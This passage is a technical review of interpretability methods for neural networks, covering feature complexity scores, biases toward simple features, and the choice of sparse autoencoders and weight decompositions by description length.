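Feature A could be the amount of blue in the image, which a probe can read from the first layer onwards. Feature B is readable only at the last layer. The network builds feature C gradually and feature D all at once, but both have the same score, so K does not show how a feature develops. K also depends on the feature's scale: if A had a variance of 0.5, its score would be 0.5, even though a probe could still read it perfectly at every layer. Fel and colleagues rely on the network's normalisation to keep variances near 1.

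The method also assumes that each layer makes the feature as easy as possible for a linear probe to read. If a layer instead encodes the feature in a form that is harder for a linear probe to read but that later layers can decode, K overstates the feature's complexity. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails early in training.

### Ten thousand features from one network

They applied the score to ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, which they trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet to an accuracy of 78.9%. Its last hidden layer has 2,048 neurons. To get around superposition, they learned a dictionary of 10,000 directions, ten per class, and approximated the layer's activations by adding up these directions in non-negative amounts. When they replaced the activations with these approximations, the network made the same prediction over 99% of the time.

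To see what the features responded to, Fel and colleagues grouped them into 150 clusters and examined 30 across the range of complexity. The simplest included detectors for sky, sea, grass, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Features of medium complexity responded to trademarks, low-resolution images and parts of people. The most complex included detectors for ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs.

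The complex features tended to take longer to learn. For each feature in the finished network, Fel and colleagues measured how well a linear probe could read it from the last hidden layer at each earlier stage of training. The correlation between how late a feature became readable and its complexity score was nearly 0.5.

Simple and complex features also reach the last layer by different routes. Each block in a ResNet50 adds the result of its computation to its input, so information can pass through the block unchanged. For the 100 simplest features, this shortcut already carried nearly all the information after the third block. The 100 most complex features built up gradually through both the shortcut and the blocks' computations. Fel and colleagues found the same trend in a second ResNet50 when they used V-information instead of their original similarity measure.

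Fel and colleagues then measured a feature's importance by how much it contributes, on average, to the score of a class. After one pass through the training data, importance and complexity seemed unrelated. After all 90 passes, the important features were mostly simple. The most important 1% had become simpler during training as the network came to compute them in earlier layers, which Fel and colleagues compare to sedimentation. They note that frequent features tend to have higher average importance, so frequency may explain part of the effect.

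Removing the most complex features noticeably reduced the network's accuracy, so explaining such a network by its simple features alone would be incomplete. Fel and colleagues call the complex ones "support features" because they matter a good deal together, though each matters little individually. They are also harder to study, since adding noise to the image changes their values more.

The score measures how much processing the network needs to compute a feature, which can differ from how hard the feature is for a person to understand. People easily recognize whiskers and ears, which are among the most complex features on the list. Fel and colleagues did not ask human raters to judge the features, and they studied only one architecture and one kind of dictionary.

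*From Input to Output* (2026), which tests automatically written explanations of features at several layers of a language model, also gives reason to doubt that features from early layers are easier to understand. The explanations at layer 0 were the most reliable guide to which inputs activate a feature. But explanations of how a feature's activity relates to its effect on the output scored higher at layer 24 (4.28) than at layer 0 (3.94).

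*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) measures complexity differently, by counting the distinct kinds of token that activate each feature in a model trained on medical data. This number rose about tenfold between layer 0 and layer 6, where it averaged 29.9. However, 92.2% of the features at layer 6 still drew most of their activity from a single clinical category. Features can therefore become much broader and still have a theme that a person could name.

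### Why simple features take up more space

An analysis may also make a network look simpler than it is by picking up its simple features and missing the rest. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, showed how this can happen by training networks on features of known difficulty. Their basic experiment used a small four-layer network with 32 binary inputs and two separate outputs. One output was for an easy feature, the value of a single input, and the other was for a hard feature, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The remaining inputs were noise.

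The network learned to perform both tasks perfectly, even on inputs outside its training set. Both features played the same role in the last hidden layer, since each determined one output through a linear readout. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the variance in that layer's activations they could predict from each feature. The easy feature accounted for over 50% and the hard one for only about 5%.

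A linear probe could read both features perfectly from this layer, so their V-information there would be equal. How much variance a feature accounts for is separate from how easy it is to read, and is weak evidence of whether the network uses it. Lampinen and colleagues could flip the output for the hard feature, without affecting the output for the easy one, by shifting the activations along the hard feature's direction. This took a smaller shift than flipping the easy feature's output did.

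The gap arises partly because the network learns the easy feature first. Training it on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap also arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. Suppose an output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. The network can check that at least one is on and that they are not both on, or it can check for each of the two acceptable combinations. These methods produce different patterns in the activations, so the variance that comes from the computation may not be fully predictable from the output. The gap disappeared only when Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first and also counted the variance predictable from all 16 combinations of that feature's four inputs. Researchers studying a language model could not make the same correction, because they don't know in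 advance which features it computes.

Many methods treat variance as a sign of importance. Principal component analysis, for example, keeps the directions along which activations vary most and discards the others. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two directions, the network still got the easy feature right every time. Its answers on the hard feature were no better than chance until they kept at least four. A plot of the top two directions shows two neat clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and a reader would reasonably conclude from it that the network does something very simple.

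Comparisons between networks can go wrong in the same way. Representational similarity analysis compares two networks by checking whether the same pairs of inputs have similar representations in both. By this measure, networks trained on the same hard tasks were less similar to one another than to networks trained only on easy tasks.

The bias also affects the dictionaries that researchers use to extract features, because most are trained to minimise squared error in reproducing activations. A dictionary can miss a feature that accounts for 5% of the variance and still reproduce the other 95%. Fel and colleagues' dictionary has this weakness too, though the 99% agreement in predictions suggests that whatever it missed rarely matters on ordinary ImageNet pictures. Ren and colleagues' disentangler nets also minimise squared error, and their method measures the size of each part by its share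 of variance, so a small complex part could still be essential to the output.

Simple features do not always account for the most variance in a network's representations. When Lampinen and colleagues trained ResNets to report the colour, texture and shape of a single object, shape accounted for the most variance, even though colour was the easiest to learn. With three objects in the image and only two possible answers per question, colour and texture accounted for more than shape. In the small networks, combining dropout with Adam, a common training algorithm, slightly reversed the bias towards simple features. Because the direction of the bias depends on the architecture and the task, no standard correction can remove it.

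Causal experiments offer some protection, but researchers often choose what to test by looking for strong patterns in the activations, so they can confirm that a simple feature matters and still miss a complex one. Lampinen and colleagues point out that this limits the conclusions of such analyses without making them false, because the high-variance features do play a part in the computation.

Testing only a network's outputs can apparently lead to the opposite mistake, which is to miss a complex feature that the network has learned. In a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and either half was enough to determine the label. The networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit and didn't change when the photograph was replaced. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026)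 returns to this task and treats the top-ranked components inside the network as its most important features. On this analysis, networks generally do respond to the photograph internally.

### Competing definitions of a simple feature

Lampinen and colleagues could call one feature easy and the other hard without much risk, because several measures agreed. The hard feature needs a deeper and wider network, more training steps and more examples. For features that a network develops by itself, the choice of measure matters more. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, finds "no consensus on the definition of 'simple'" and reviews seven proposals. On these, a feature is simple if:

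- a decision boundary with few straight pieces captures it;
- it varies slowly with the input;
- a model with few parameters can learn it;
- a linear probe can read it from an untrained network;
- it depends on a low-dimensional projection of the input;
- it has low Kolmogorov complexity;
- it has a low score on Fel and colleagues' measure.

None of the seven measures refers to a person. Paren expects them to be highly correlated in practice, except for carefully constructed functions, because each reflects in some way how much information it takes to describe the feature.

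The functions in Paren's experiments show how far the definitions can diverge. Suppose a feature depends on a hidden set of 10 out of 20 binary inputs. There are 184,756 possible sets, so specifying one takes about 17.5 bits. The feature could be parity (whether an odd number of the 10 are on) or majority (whether more than half are on). The rest of the rule is short in both cases, so the two features have about the same description length. But a network can compute majority with a single weighted sum and a threshold. It can't compute parity that way, and parity is a standard example of a function that is hard for gradient-based training to learn.

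*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) proposes measuring simplicity by the degree of a polynomial that represents the network's function. By this measure, reading one input has degree 1, and the parity of four inputs has degree 4. The paper says a useful measure should apply across tasks and architectures, work on large trained models, and be something that training can optimise. Existing measures have trouble meeting all three requirements. For instance, results about networks that favour small weights define simplicity precisely but mostly apply to restricted kinds of network. Small or sparse weights can also be misleading, because different weights can compute the same function. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) calls it "false simplicity" when only the way of writing down the network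 is simple.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, go back to minimum description length. In their theory, a network that learns from N examples relies on whichever feature minimises

$$L(p)+N\cdot D(p),$$

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe a predictor p that uses the feature, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that its errors cost. Suppose that a predictor based on background colour takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per label, while one based on an object's shape takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1. Colour gives the shorter total up to 4,500 examples, and shape gives the shorter total after that. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits that also contained a misleading colour and a watermark that was informative but hard to learn. They report that the features networks relied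 on changed with the amount of data in the order the theory predicts.

If Marty and colleagues are right, a network's reliance on a simple feature may mean only that it had too little data to justify a more complex one. They also note that L(p) depends on the learning algorithm, which may have built-in knowledge that shortens the description of some predictors. Paren's experiments support this. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, handled noisy features better than plain multilayer networks did, but had difficulty with complex features, even highly predictive ones, that the plain networks learned increasingly well as the amount of data grew. Paren did not match the two kinds of network for size or training settings, so the difference may not be due to architecture alone.

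## Choosing sparse autoencoders by description length

Fel and colleagues had to decide how many features to look for in an image classifier before they could score them. They chose a dictionary of 10,000, and a different size would have given them different features to score. Researchers who study language models face the same choice when they train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They often judge an SAE by its sparsity, or how few features it uses on each input. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose judging it by description length instead.

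### Sparse autoencoders and L0

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a layer's activation vector x and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary, with most strengths equal to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get $\hat x$, an approximation of x. If h is the list of strengths, the usual training objective is to minimise

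$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths times λ, a number the researcher chooses, and it pushes most strengths to zero. The dictionary normally has many more features than x has entries, so an SAE can give separate directions to features that the layer stores in superposition.

L0 is the average number of features active on an input. The penalty in the formula controls L0 only indirectly, so newer designs set it directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest features on each input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that this gives every input the same number of features even though some inputs may contain more structure than others. A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one.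 The researcher also has to choose the dictionary's width without knowing how many features the network has.

L0 became the usual proxy for interpretability partly because it is easier to compute than human ratings are to collect. It also has some intuitive appeal, because it counts the active features, which are the only ones a person has to look up to find out what a layer represents on one input. That might mean reading 65 labels instead of 768 unlabeled numbers.

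But L0 does not count how many labels the person has to learn. Widening the dictionary usually allows a lower L0 at the same reconstruction error. At the extreme, the dictionary has one entry for every activation vector in the data, and L0 is 1. Such an SAE is a lookup table, and reading it would be no easier than reading the data.

Milder versions of this happen in practice. As the dictionary grows, a feature for "math" tends to split into features for "algebra", "geometry" and so on, an effect known as feature splitting. Some splits are useful because they capture a distinction that the smaller dictionary missed, but others are not. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite, for example, an SAE that learned dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

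### An SAE as a message

Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine using an SAE to send a layer's activations to a friend who will accept a small error. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each input, the strengths of the active features. The friend runs the decoder on these strengths to recover the activations within that error. This is a two-part code like the ones described earlier, with the decoder as the hypothesis and the strengths as the data encoded with its help.

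Suppose that an input has L0 active features out of D in the dictionary. Naming one feature takes $\log_2 D$ bits, and giving its strength takes B bits, where B depends on how finely the sender rounds. The description length per input is then at most about

$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D).$$

Lowering L0 shortens the message, but it usually requires a larger D, so identifying each feature takes more bits. The bound is loose because it includes bits for the order in which the sender lists the features, which the receiver doesn't need, and because it uses equally long codes for common and rare features. Adding up the entropies of the individual features gives a tighter bound.

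The shortest possible message would probably come from a nonlinear autoencoder whose codes a person could not read, so Ayonrinde and colleagues add a condition called independent additivity. It requires the explanation of several active features to be approximately the sum of their separate explanations. Without this condition, a reader would have to consider features in combination, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has over 300 million pairs. Ordinary SAEs meet the condition because their decoders only add directions. Decoders that arrange features in trees, where a feature such as "bird" can be active only if "animal" is, also meet it.

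Independent additivity rules out some unreadable codes, but not all. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept that a layer's raw activations satisfy this condition, since each neuron adds its own direction to the sum, yet they also describe those activations as entangled and uninterpretable.

Their procedure for choosing an SAE has five steps:

1. Set a tolerance for the loss. This can be the SAE's reconstruction error or the language model's own prediction loss when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations.
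2. Train SAEs of different widths and sparsities that stay within the tolerance.
3. Round the feature strengths more and more coarsely until the loss reaches the tolerance.
4. Compute the entropy of each feature's rounded strengths and add up the results.
5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

This requires training many SAEs to select one, which Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge may be expensive. The choice of SAE may also depend on the tolerance. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* asked whether one SAE might be better when few bits are available and another when there are more. One author expected so, at least with a fixed bit rate, but had not tested it rigorously.

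### The GPT-2 example

Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate the bound with an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2, a small language model with 768 activations per layer. They compare the SAE with sending the raw activations and with a dictionary that has an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). They allow 7 bits for each strength.

| Code | L0 | Dictionary size | Bits per token, as published | Bits per token, by the bound |
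|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | 768 | none | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One entry per sequence | 1 | $50{,}257^{128}$ | 13,993 | 2,006 |

For the SAE, $\log_2 25{,}000$ is about 14.6, so the code takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits. The raw activations take 768 × 7, or 5,376 bits, because no names have to be encoded. The published figure for the dictionary of sequences, 13,993 bits, does not follow from the bound. Naming one of $50{,}257^{128}$ entries takes 128 × 15.6, or about 1,999 bits, and the strength adds 7, for a total of 2,006. When a reader on the forum could not reproduce the published figure, one of the authors explained that they had multiplied 1,999 by 7. With the correction, the SAE still has the shortest code, but the dictionary of sequences moves from last place to second, well ahead of the raw activations.

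The dictionary of sequences would do even better if it listed only the activation vectors that occur in the dataset. For a dataset of a million tokens, naming one of a million entries takes about 20 bits, and the message would take 27 bits per token, about a fiftieth of what the SAE's takes.

It wins only because the bound leaves out the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that the sender transmits the decoder once, so with enough data it adds a negligible number of bits per token. This is true of the SAE, whose decoder takes 25,000 × 768 × 7 bits, or about 134 million, at 7 bits per weight. The SAE saves 3,971 bits per token compared with the raw activations, so after about 34,000 tokens the total savings exceed the size of the decoder. Over a million tokens, the decoder adds only 134 bits per token.

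The argument fails for a dictionary that grows with the data. Each new token adds an entry of 768 numbers, which takes 5,376 bits to send, the same as the token's raw activations. The sender must also transmit the entry's name and strength, so the lookup table always takes more bits than the raw activations, however much data there is. Description length therefore rules out the extreme case, but only if the total includes the dictionary. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) describes a training objective that includes a penalty for the dictionary. The objective sums one term for the remaining error, one for the feature strengths and one for every dictionary entry in use.

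Ayonrinde and colleagues concede that their comparison is slightly unfair in another way, because the SAE reproduces only 93% of the variance in the activations while they treat the alternatives as exact. A standard bound from information theory shows that an ideal code allowed to lose 7% of the variance needs at most $\tfrac12\log_2(1/0.07)\approx 1.92$ bits per activation, or 1,473 bits for all 768. The SAE's figure is also an upper bound, and a better code would lower it. Still, most of the SAE's nearly fourfold advantage over the raw activations seems to come from its lower accuracy.

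### Handwritten digits

A fairer comparison holds the error fixed. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs of different widths and sparsities on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, and compared those with the same error on test images. About 5 bits per strength were enough to keep the effect of rounding small.

In narrow SAEs with a high L0, most of the bits encoded the strengths of the many active features. These features were small fragments of digits or, in the densest SAEs, patterns spread over the image. In very wide SAEs with a low L0, most of the bits specified which features were active, and the features looked like whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description lay between these extremes. Its features looked like pen strokes, each of which could belong to several digits.

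The result is encouraging because most people would describe a digit's shape by its strokes, and the procedure doesn't specify strokes. It is limited, though, because the SAEs described images rather than a network's activations, and Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the features by looking at them, without human raters. Language models also have no equivalent of pen strokes that everyone would recognise as the right features.

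Tests on artificial data, where the true number of features is known, give some support to choosing autoencoders by description length. In a 2023 note, *Features as the Simplest Factorization*, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measured how the information needed to describe such data varied with dictionary size. According to Ayonrinde and colleagues, the entropy "bounced" at sizes that matched the true number of features. The Anthropic researchers suggested defining features as the simplest factorisation of the activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues claim, more weakly, that features are parts of an explanation and that a simpler explanation is better if all else is equal.

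### When to add a combined feature

Ayonrinde and colleagues use a small model to show how description length could limit feature splitting. Suppose a layer represents two properties, such as "red" and "triangle", each of which is either present or absent. An SAE can learn one feature for each property and activate both for a red triangle. Or it can learn three features that are never active together: red but not a triangle, a triangle but not red, and red triangle. Both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly.

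With three features, L0 is always lower, because a red triangle activates one feature rather than two. Description length is the sum of the features' entropies, so it depends on how often the properties occur together. A feature that is active with probability $p$ has an entropy of $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits. The table shows the result when A and B are each present on 10% of inputs.

| Inputs with both A and B | L0, two features | L0, three features | Bits, two features | Bits, three features |
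|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2.5% | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

If A and B are independent, two features give the shorter description. The two descriptions are equally long at about 2.5%, and when A and B usually occur together, the combined feature saves over a quarter of the bits. A researcher who chose by L0 would pick three features in every row.

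This seems closer to how people use concepts. We have a word for thunderstorms because thunder and heavy rain often come together, but no word for red triangles. However, nobody has shown that a combined feature becomes helpful to a person at the same point where it starts to save bits.

The break-even point also depends on sending each feature separately. When A and B occur together on 8% of inputs, a code that used the correlation between them could send both in 0.680 bits, slightly less than the 0.685 bits for three features. There would then be no reason to add the combined feature. Independent additivity rules out such a code for ordinary SAEs, so the argument for "red triangle" depends on an assumption about what readers can handle as well as on compression.

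The terminology varies. *Tree SAE* (2026) calls the red triangle feature composition and uses "splitting" only for a general concept dividing into specialised ones, such as punctuation marks into commas and question marks.

### Feature absorption

If one concept includes another, a sparsity penalty can damage the feature for the general concept. *A is for Absorption* (2024) named this effect feature absorption and found it in hundreds of SAEs trained on language models. A feature that seems to track a general concept fails to activate on some clear examples because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, one feature in an SAE for the language model Gemma 2 activates on words that start with S, but not on "short". In an example from *Tree SAE*, a feature for female names might activate on every female name except Lily, because the dictionary also has a feature for Lily.

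A derivation in *sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption*, a forum post, shows why training produces these gaps. Suppose that "animal" and "elephant" are perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, each of length 1, and that "elephant" never occurs without "animal". Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The SAE's animal feature then responds to $f_1-\delta f_2$ and contributes $f_1$ to the reconstruction. Its elephant feature responds to $f_2$ and contributes $f_2+\delta f_1$. On an elephant, the animal feature has strength 1 − δ and the elephant feature has strength 1, so the reconstruction is

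$$(1-\delta)f_1+(f_2+\delta f_1)=f_1+f_2 .$$

The reconstruction is correct for every value of δ, both for elephants and for other animals. But the strengths add up to 2 − δ, so a penalty on their sum is smallest when δ = 1 and the animal feature does not activate on elephants. The post points out that this could matter for safety work. A feature that seems to detect deception might not activate on one particular kind of deception, and researchers could not tell this from its label.

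Replacing L0 with description length does not automatically solve the problem. Suppose "animal" is present on 10% of inputs and half of those are about birds. For features that are either on or off, the same entropy formula gives the following results.

| Features | L0 | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and bird, sent separately | 0.15 | 0.755 |
| Bird and non-bird animal (full absorption) | 0.10 | 0.573 |
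| Animal, then bird only if animal is active | 0.15 | 0.569 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare only the last two codes. They show that the hierarchical code is always shorter and present this as a case where description length gives a better answer than sparsity. They are right, but the difference in this example is less than 1%. It is larger for common concepts. If animals appear in half of all inputs and birds in a quarter, the hierarchical code takes 1.50 bits and the other takes 1.62. An ordinary SAE cannot use the hierarchical code, because its features have no parents. Among the codes it can use, full absorption is by far the shortest. A researcher who selects ordinary SAEs by description length will therefore still get gaps in the general features, and avoiding them requires a different architecture.

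Several architectures try to do this. *Tree SAE* builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. Matryoshka SAEs require the first features in the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by themselves, so gaps in a general feature increase the reconstruction error. According to *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, absorption also disappears in small artificial examples if the encoder and decoder must use the same directions. Bushnaq and colleagues instead claim to avoid feature splitting by decomposing the network's weights, as the next section explains.

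An L0 penalty can also favour the opposite mistake, in which a general feature replaces the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too. Suppose that k related concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, are active at once. An SAE with one feature for each pays a penalty of λk and makes no error. An SAE with a single "fruit" feature pays only λ, but it makes an error of α² for each concept, where α measures how far the concept differs from fruit in general. The single feature is cheaper when

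$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two active concepts and about 0.31 with five. In all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tested on artificial data, the switch happened within 15% of the predicted value. A researcher's choice of λ can thus decide whether a dictionary contains features for individual fruits or only one for fruit in general, and neither outcome shows how the network divides the concepts.

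### Random networks, random seeds and lost information

An SAE with a short code and clearly labeled features may still reveal little about what the network has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual automatic scores do not distinguish a trained language model from one with random weights. This can happen because a random network still turns different words into different activations, so an SAE can find features that respond to particular words, and a language model can label them. The labels then describe the text accurately even though the network hasn't learned anything.

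A random layer could serve as a control, much as Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a randomised copy. If a trained layer's activations had a much shorter code than a random layer's at the same error, the difference would have to come from training. Ayonrinde and colleagues do not make this comparison. The trained layer's code might not be shorter, since a network that has learned more about its input may have more to describe.

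SAEs trained on the same network can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one case, SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of them. TopK SAEs varied more than those trained with the older penalty on the sum of feature strengths, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations rather than listing the features the model truly uses. If two SAEs have equally short codes but mostly different features, description length gives no reason to favor either one.

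Usefulness might resolve the question, since Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to predict or control a network. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared interpretability with usefulness in 90 SAEs for three language models. They scored interpretability automatically, as described earlier, with a language model as the judge. To measure usefulness, they added a feature's direction to the activations while the model was writing, then gave the text a combined score for how well it expressed the concept, followed the instructions and read as fluent prose.

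The SAEs' interpretability and steering scores had a rank correlation of only 0.298. In a random pair of SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When Wang and colleagues kept only the features with the largest effect on the model's next word, steering improved but the correlation fell to about zero.

These findings count against treating a good label as evidence of control. They are weaker evidence about prediction, which steering does not test, and they do not involve description length. The correlation was higher among sparser SAEs. It was 0.54 among those with an L0 of about 50, and absent or slightly negative among those with an L0 of 520 or more. Each group had only 15 SAEs, so this trend is uncertain.

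Another problem is the tolerance that the five-step procedure starts from. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) proves that two SAEs can have the same reconstruction error and L0 but preserve different information. In his example, the activations have two entries, and each SAE distorts a different entry and leaves the other intact. Their errors are equal, but a linear probe for a property that depends on the first entry works perfectly with only one of them. Both SAEs would pass step 1, and their code lengths would not reveal the difference.

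Deshpande's remedy is to add a term to the training objective that penalises changes in what linear probes can read after they are retrained on the reconstruction. In three runs on GPT-2, this reduced the changes by 10.6% to 11.4% without increasing reconstruction error. About two thirds of randomly chosen properties became easier to read, but the model did worse with the new reconstructions on a test of identifying which person in a sentence receives something. A similar SAE for the model Pythia showed no improvement in probes that use only a few features.

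Ayonrinde and colleagues' own procedure offers partial protection, because the tolerance can apply to the language model's prediction loss. An SAE that discarded information the model relies on would then fail step 1. But this loss is averaged over ordinary text, so it would barely change if the SAE dropped a feature that matters only in rare situations, which are often the ones safety researchers care about.

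### The class of explanations

Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote the MDL-SAE paper, had set out much of its reasoning in a research agenda earlier in 2024. He described interpretability as a search for descriptions of a network that are both accurate and short. He argued that SAEs do well on both counts because training for low reconstruction error makes the description accurate and the sparsity penalty makes it short. He acknowledged that there was no formal reason to expect a sparse code to have a short explanation in words, only the observation that this seemed to work.

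One researcher objected in the online discussion that an SAE isn't a shorter description in any meaningful sense. It uses fewer features on each input, but it has more features in total and a higher loss, and if a higher loss is acceptable, training a smaller network also gives a shorter description. Sharkey replied that the description should cover the network's behaviour on a dataset, not the network alone. If a dictionary had one feature per input, its description would grow with the dataset, whereas features that recur across many inputs keep the description short. The worked figures for GPT-2 support him on this point.

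The critic then asked which class of explanations Sharkey had in mind when he called SAEs short. If every computer program counts as an explanation, some program almost certainly describes the same behaviour in far fewer bits than an SAE. If only sums of directions count, the claim depends mostly on the choice of that class, which needs its own defence. Sharkey said he had no formal definition. Another participant suggested measuring the length of formal proofs about the network's behaviour, an approach discussed later.

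MDL-SAEs answer part of the challenge. Ayonrinde and colleagues specify what the code describes (a layer's activations on a dataset), how much error is allowed, and which decoders are allowed (those that satisfy independent additivity). Within those limits, it makes sense to call one SAE's description shorter than another's. But the activations are only one of the four objects a researcher might want to describe.

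Comparing a wider class of models can also change which one has the shortest description. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaced single directions with small blocks of directions that switch on and off together. The position of a point within a block can represent a property with several dimensions, such as the orientation of a curve. All three of the paper's designs had shorter description lengths than SAEs on the activations of DINOv3, a vision model. Most of the concepts these designs recovered had between two and four dimensions.

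They also tested the methods on artificial data made by adding up known shapes such as circles and spheres. Their block designs recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each shape. The best match in a TopK SAE recovered only about 53%, because the SAE split each shape across separate features. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, they found that the well-known curve-detecting neurons, each of which responds to a particular angle, all read from one continuous structure.

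A person who studied an ordinary SAE of such a network might label a dozen curve features correctly and never notice that they form a single circle. With a block, the person has fewer things to learn, but each takes more explaining, because the label "curve" is incomplete without a map from positions to angles. The comparison of code lengths favours blocks, but it does not measure the effort of learning that map.

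## Splitting a network's weights into parts with short descriptions

A dictionary of features, whether single directions or blocks, describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the weights produced them or what later layers do with them. To find that out, a reader has to trace how each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next, and SAE training doesn't limit the number of these connections. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that feature splitting makes this worse, because every extra feature brings extra connections. A layer that only rotates its input does something simple, but dictionaries of 25,000 features each before and after it would have 625 million possible connections.

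Braun and colleagues describe a network's weights, starting from the idea that the network doesn't need all its mechanisms for every input. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers. If so, they contend, a single direction in the space of all the network's weights implements this fact. Removing the weights along that direction should change the output only when the network uses the fact. They can then define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. By this definition, "cat or car" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism dedicated to it.

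### Counting the parts a network uses

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes the network's weights as a sum of C components, each with an entry for every weight. The components should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few as possible on any one input, and each should be simple. They measure simplicity by rank. A rank-one matrix reads its input along one direction and writes its output along another, and a matrix of rank r is a sum of r rank-one matrices.

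The second and third aims come from the minimum description length principle. To tell a receiver which parts of the network matter on an input x, a sender needs

$$L(x)=\sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x}\big(\log_2 C+\alpha\,r_c\big)$$

bits, where $r_c$ is the total rank of component c over all the weight matrices and α is a number of bits per unit of rank. Braun and colleagues call this mechanistic description length.

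Suppose a network has 1,000 components and uses 10 of them on some input. Naming one component takes $\log_2 1000\approx 10$ bits, so naming all 10 takes about 100 bits, or 78 if their order doesn't matter. If each component has rank one and α is 8, each active component adds 8 bits to the 100, for a total of about 180. Giving an 8-bit strength for all 1,000 components would take 8,000 bits.

If two rank-one pieces are always active together, treating them as one component means naming one component instead of two, which saves about 10 bits each time they are active. If they are only sometimes active together, merging them means describing both even when the network needs only one. The parameter α determines how often they must be active together for merging to be worthwhile. At α = 0, everything merges into a single component, which is the original network. As α grows without limit, all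 the components end up with rank one. The user must choose a value in between.

The formula leaves out the content of the components, much as the bound for SAEs left out the decoder, and this permits a similar kind of cheating. One could train a separate network for each task, unrelated to anything in the original, and add a last component equal to the original weights minus all the others. The components would sum exactly to the original weights, and each input would need only one of them. Braun and colleagues exclude this by requiring that removing the unused components, partly or wholly and in any combination, does not affect the output. The example fails this requirement because removing some of the task networks while keeping the last component would ruin the output.

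APD only approximates this condition. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much every component influences the output, then keeps the k most influential and trains their sum to reproduce the original output. Braun and colleagues tested it on toy networks, including one that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, and found components that corresponded closely to the individual functions. They also report that every component takes as much memory as the whole network, that the results are sensitive to settings such as k, and that gradient estimates of influence can be wrong. Rank also depends on how the network is laid out, so a computation may count as more complex when it is spread over two layers than when it fits in one.

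### Random ablation

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed the first three weaknesses. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces called subcomponents, which need far less memory. Small trained networks predict each subcomponent's causal importance, a number from 0 to 1 for how much the original network needs it on a given input. SPD then scales down the less important subcomponents by random amounts and trains the result to match the original network's output, so it needs neither gradient estimates of influence nor a fixed k.

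One test used a toy network that squeezes five features into two dimensions, with an added matrix that passes its input through unchanged. SPD had many more subcomponents available but used only seven: one for each feature and two for the added matrix, the fewest that can add up to it. APD failed on this network. It had also tended to make its components about 10% too small, while SPD's were within about 3% of the right size.

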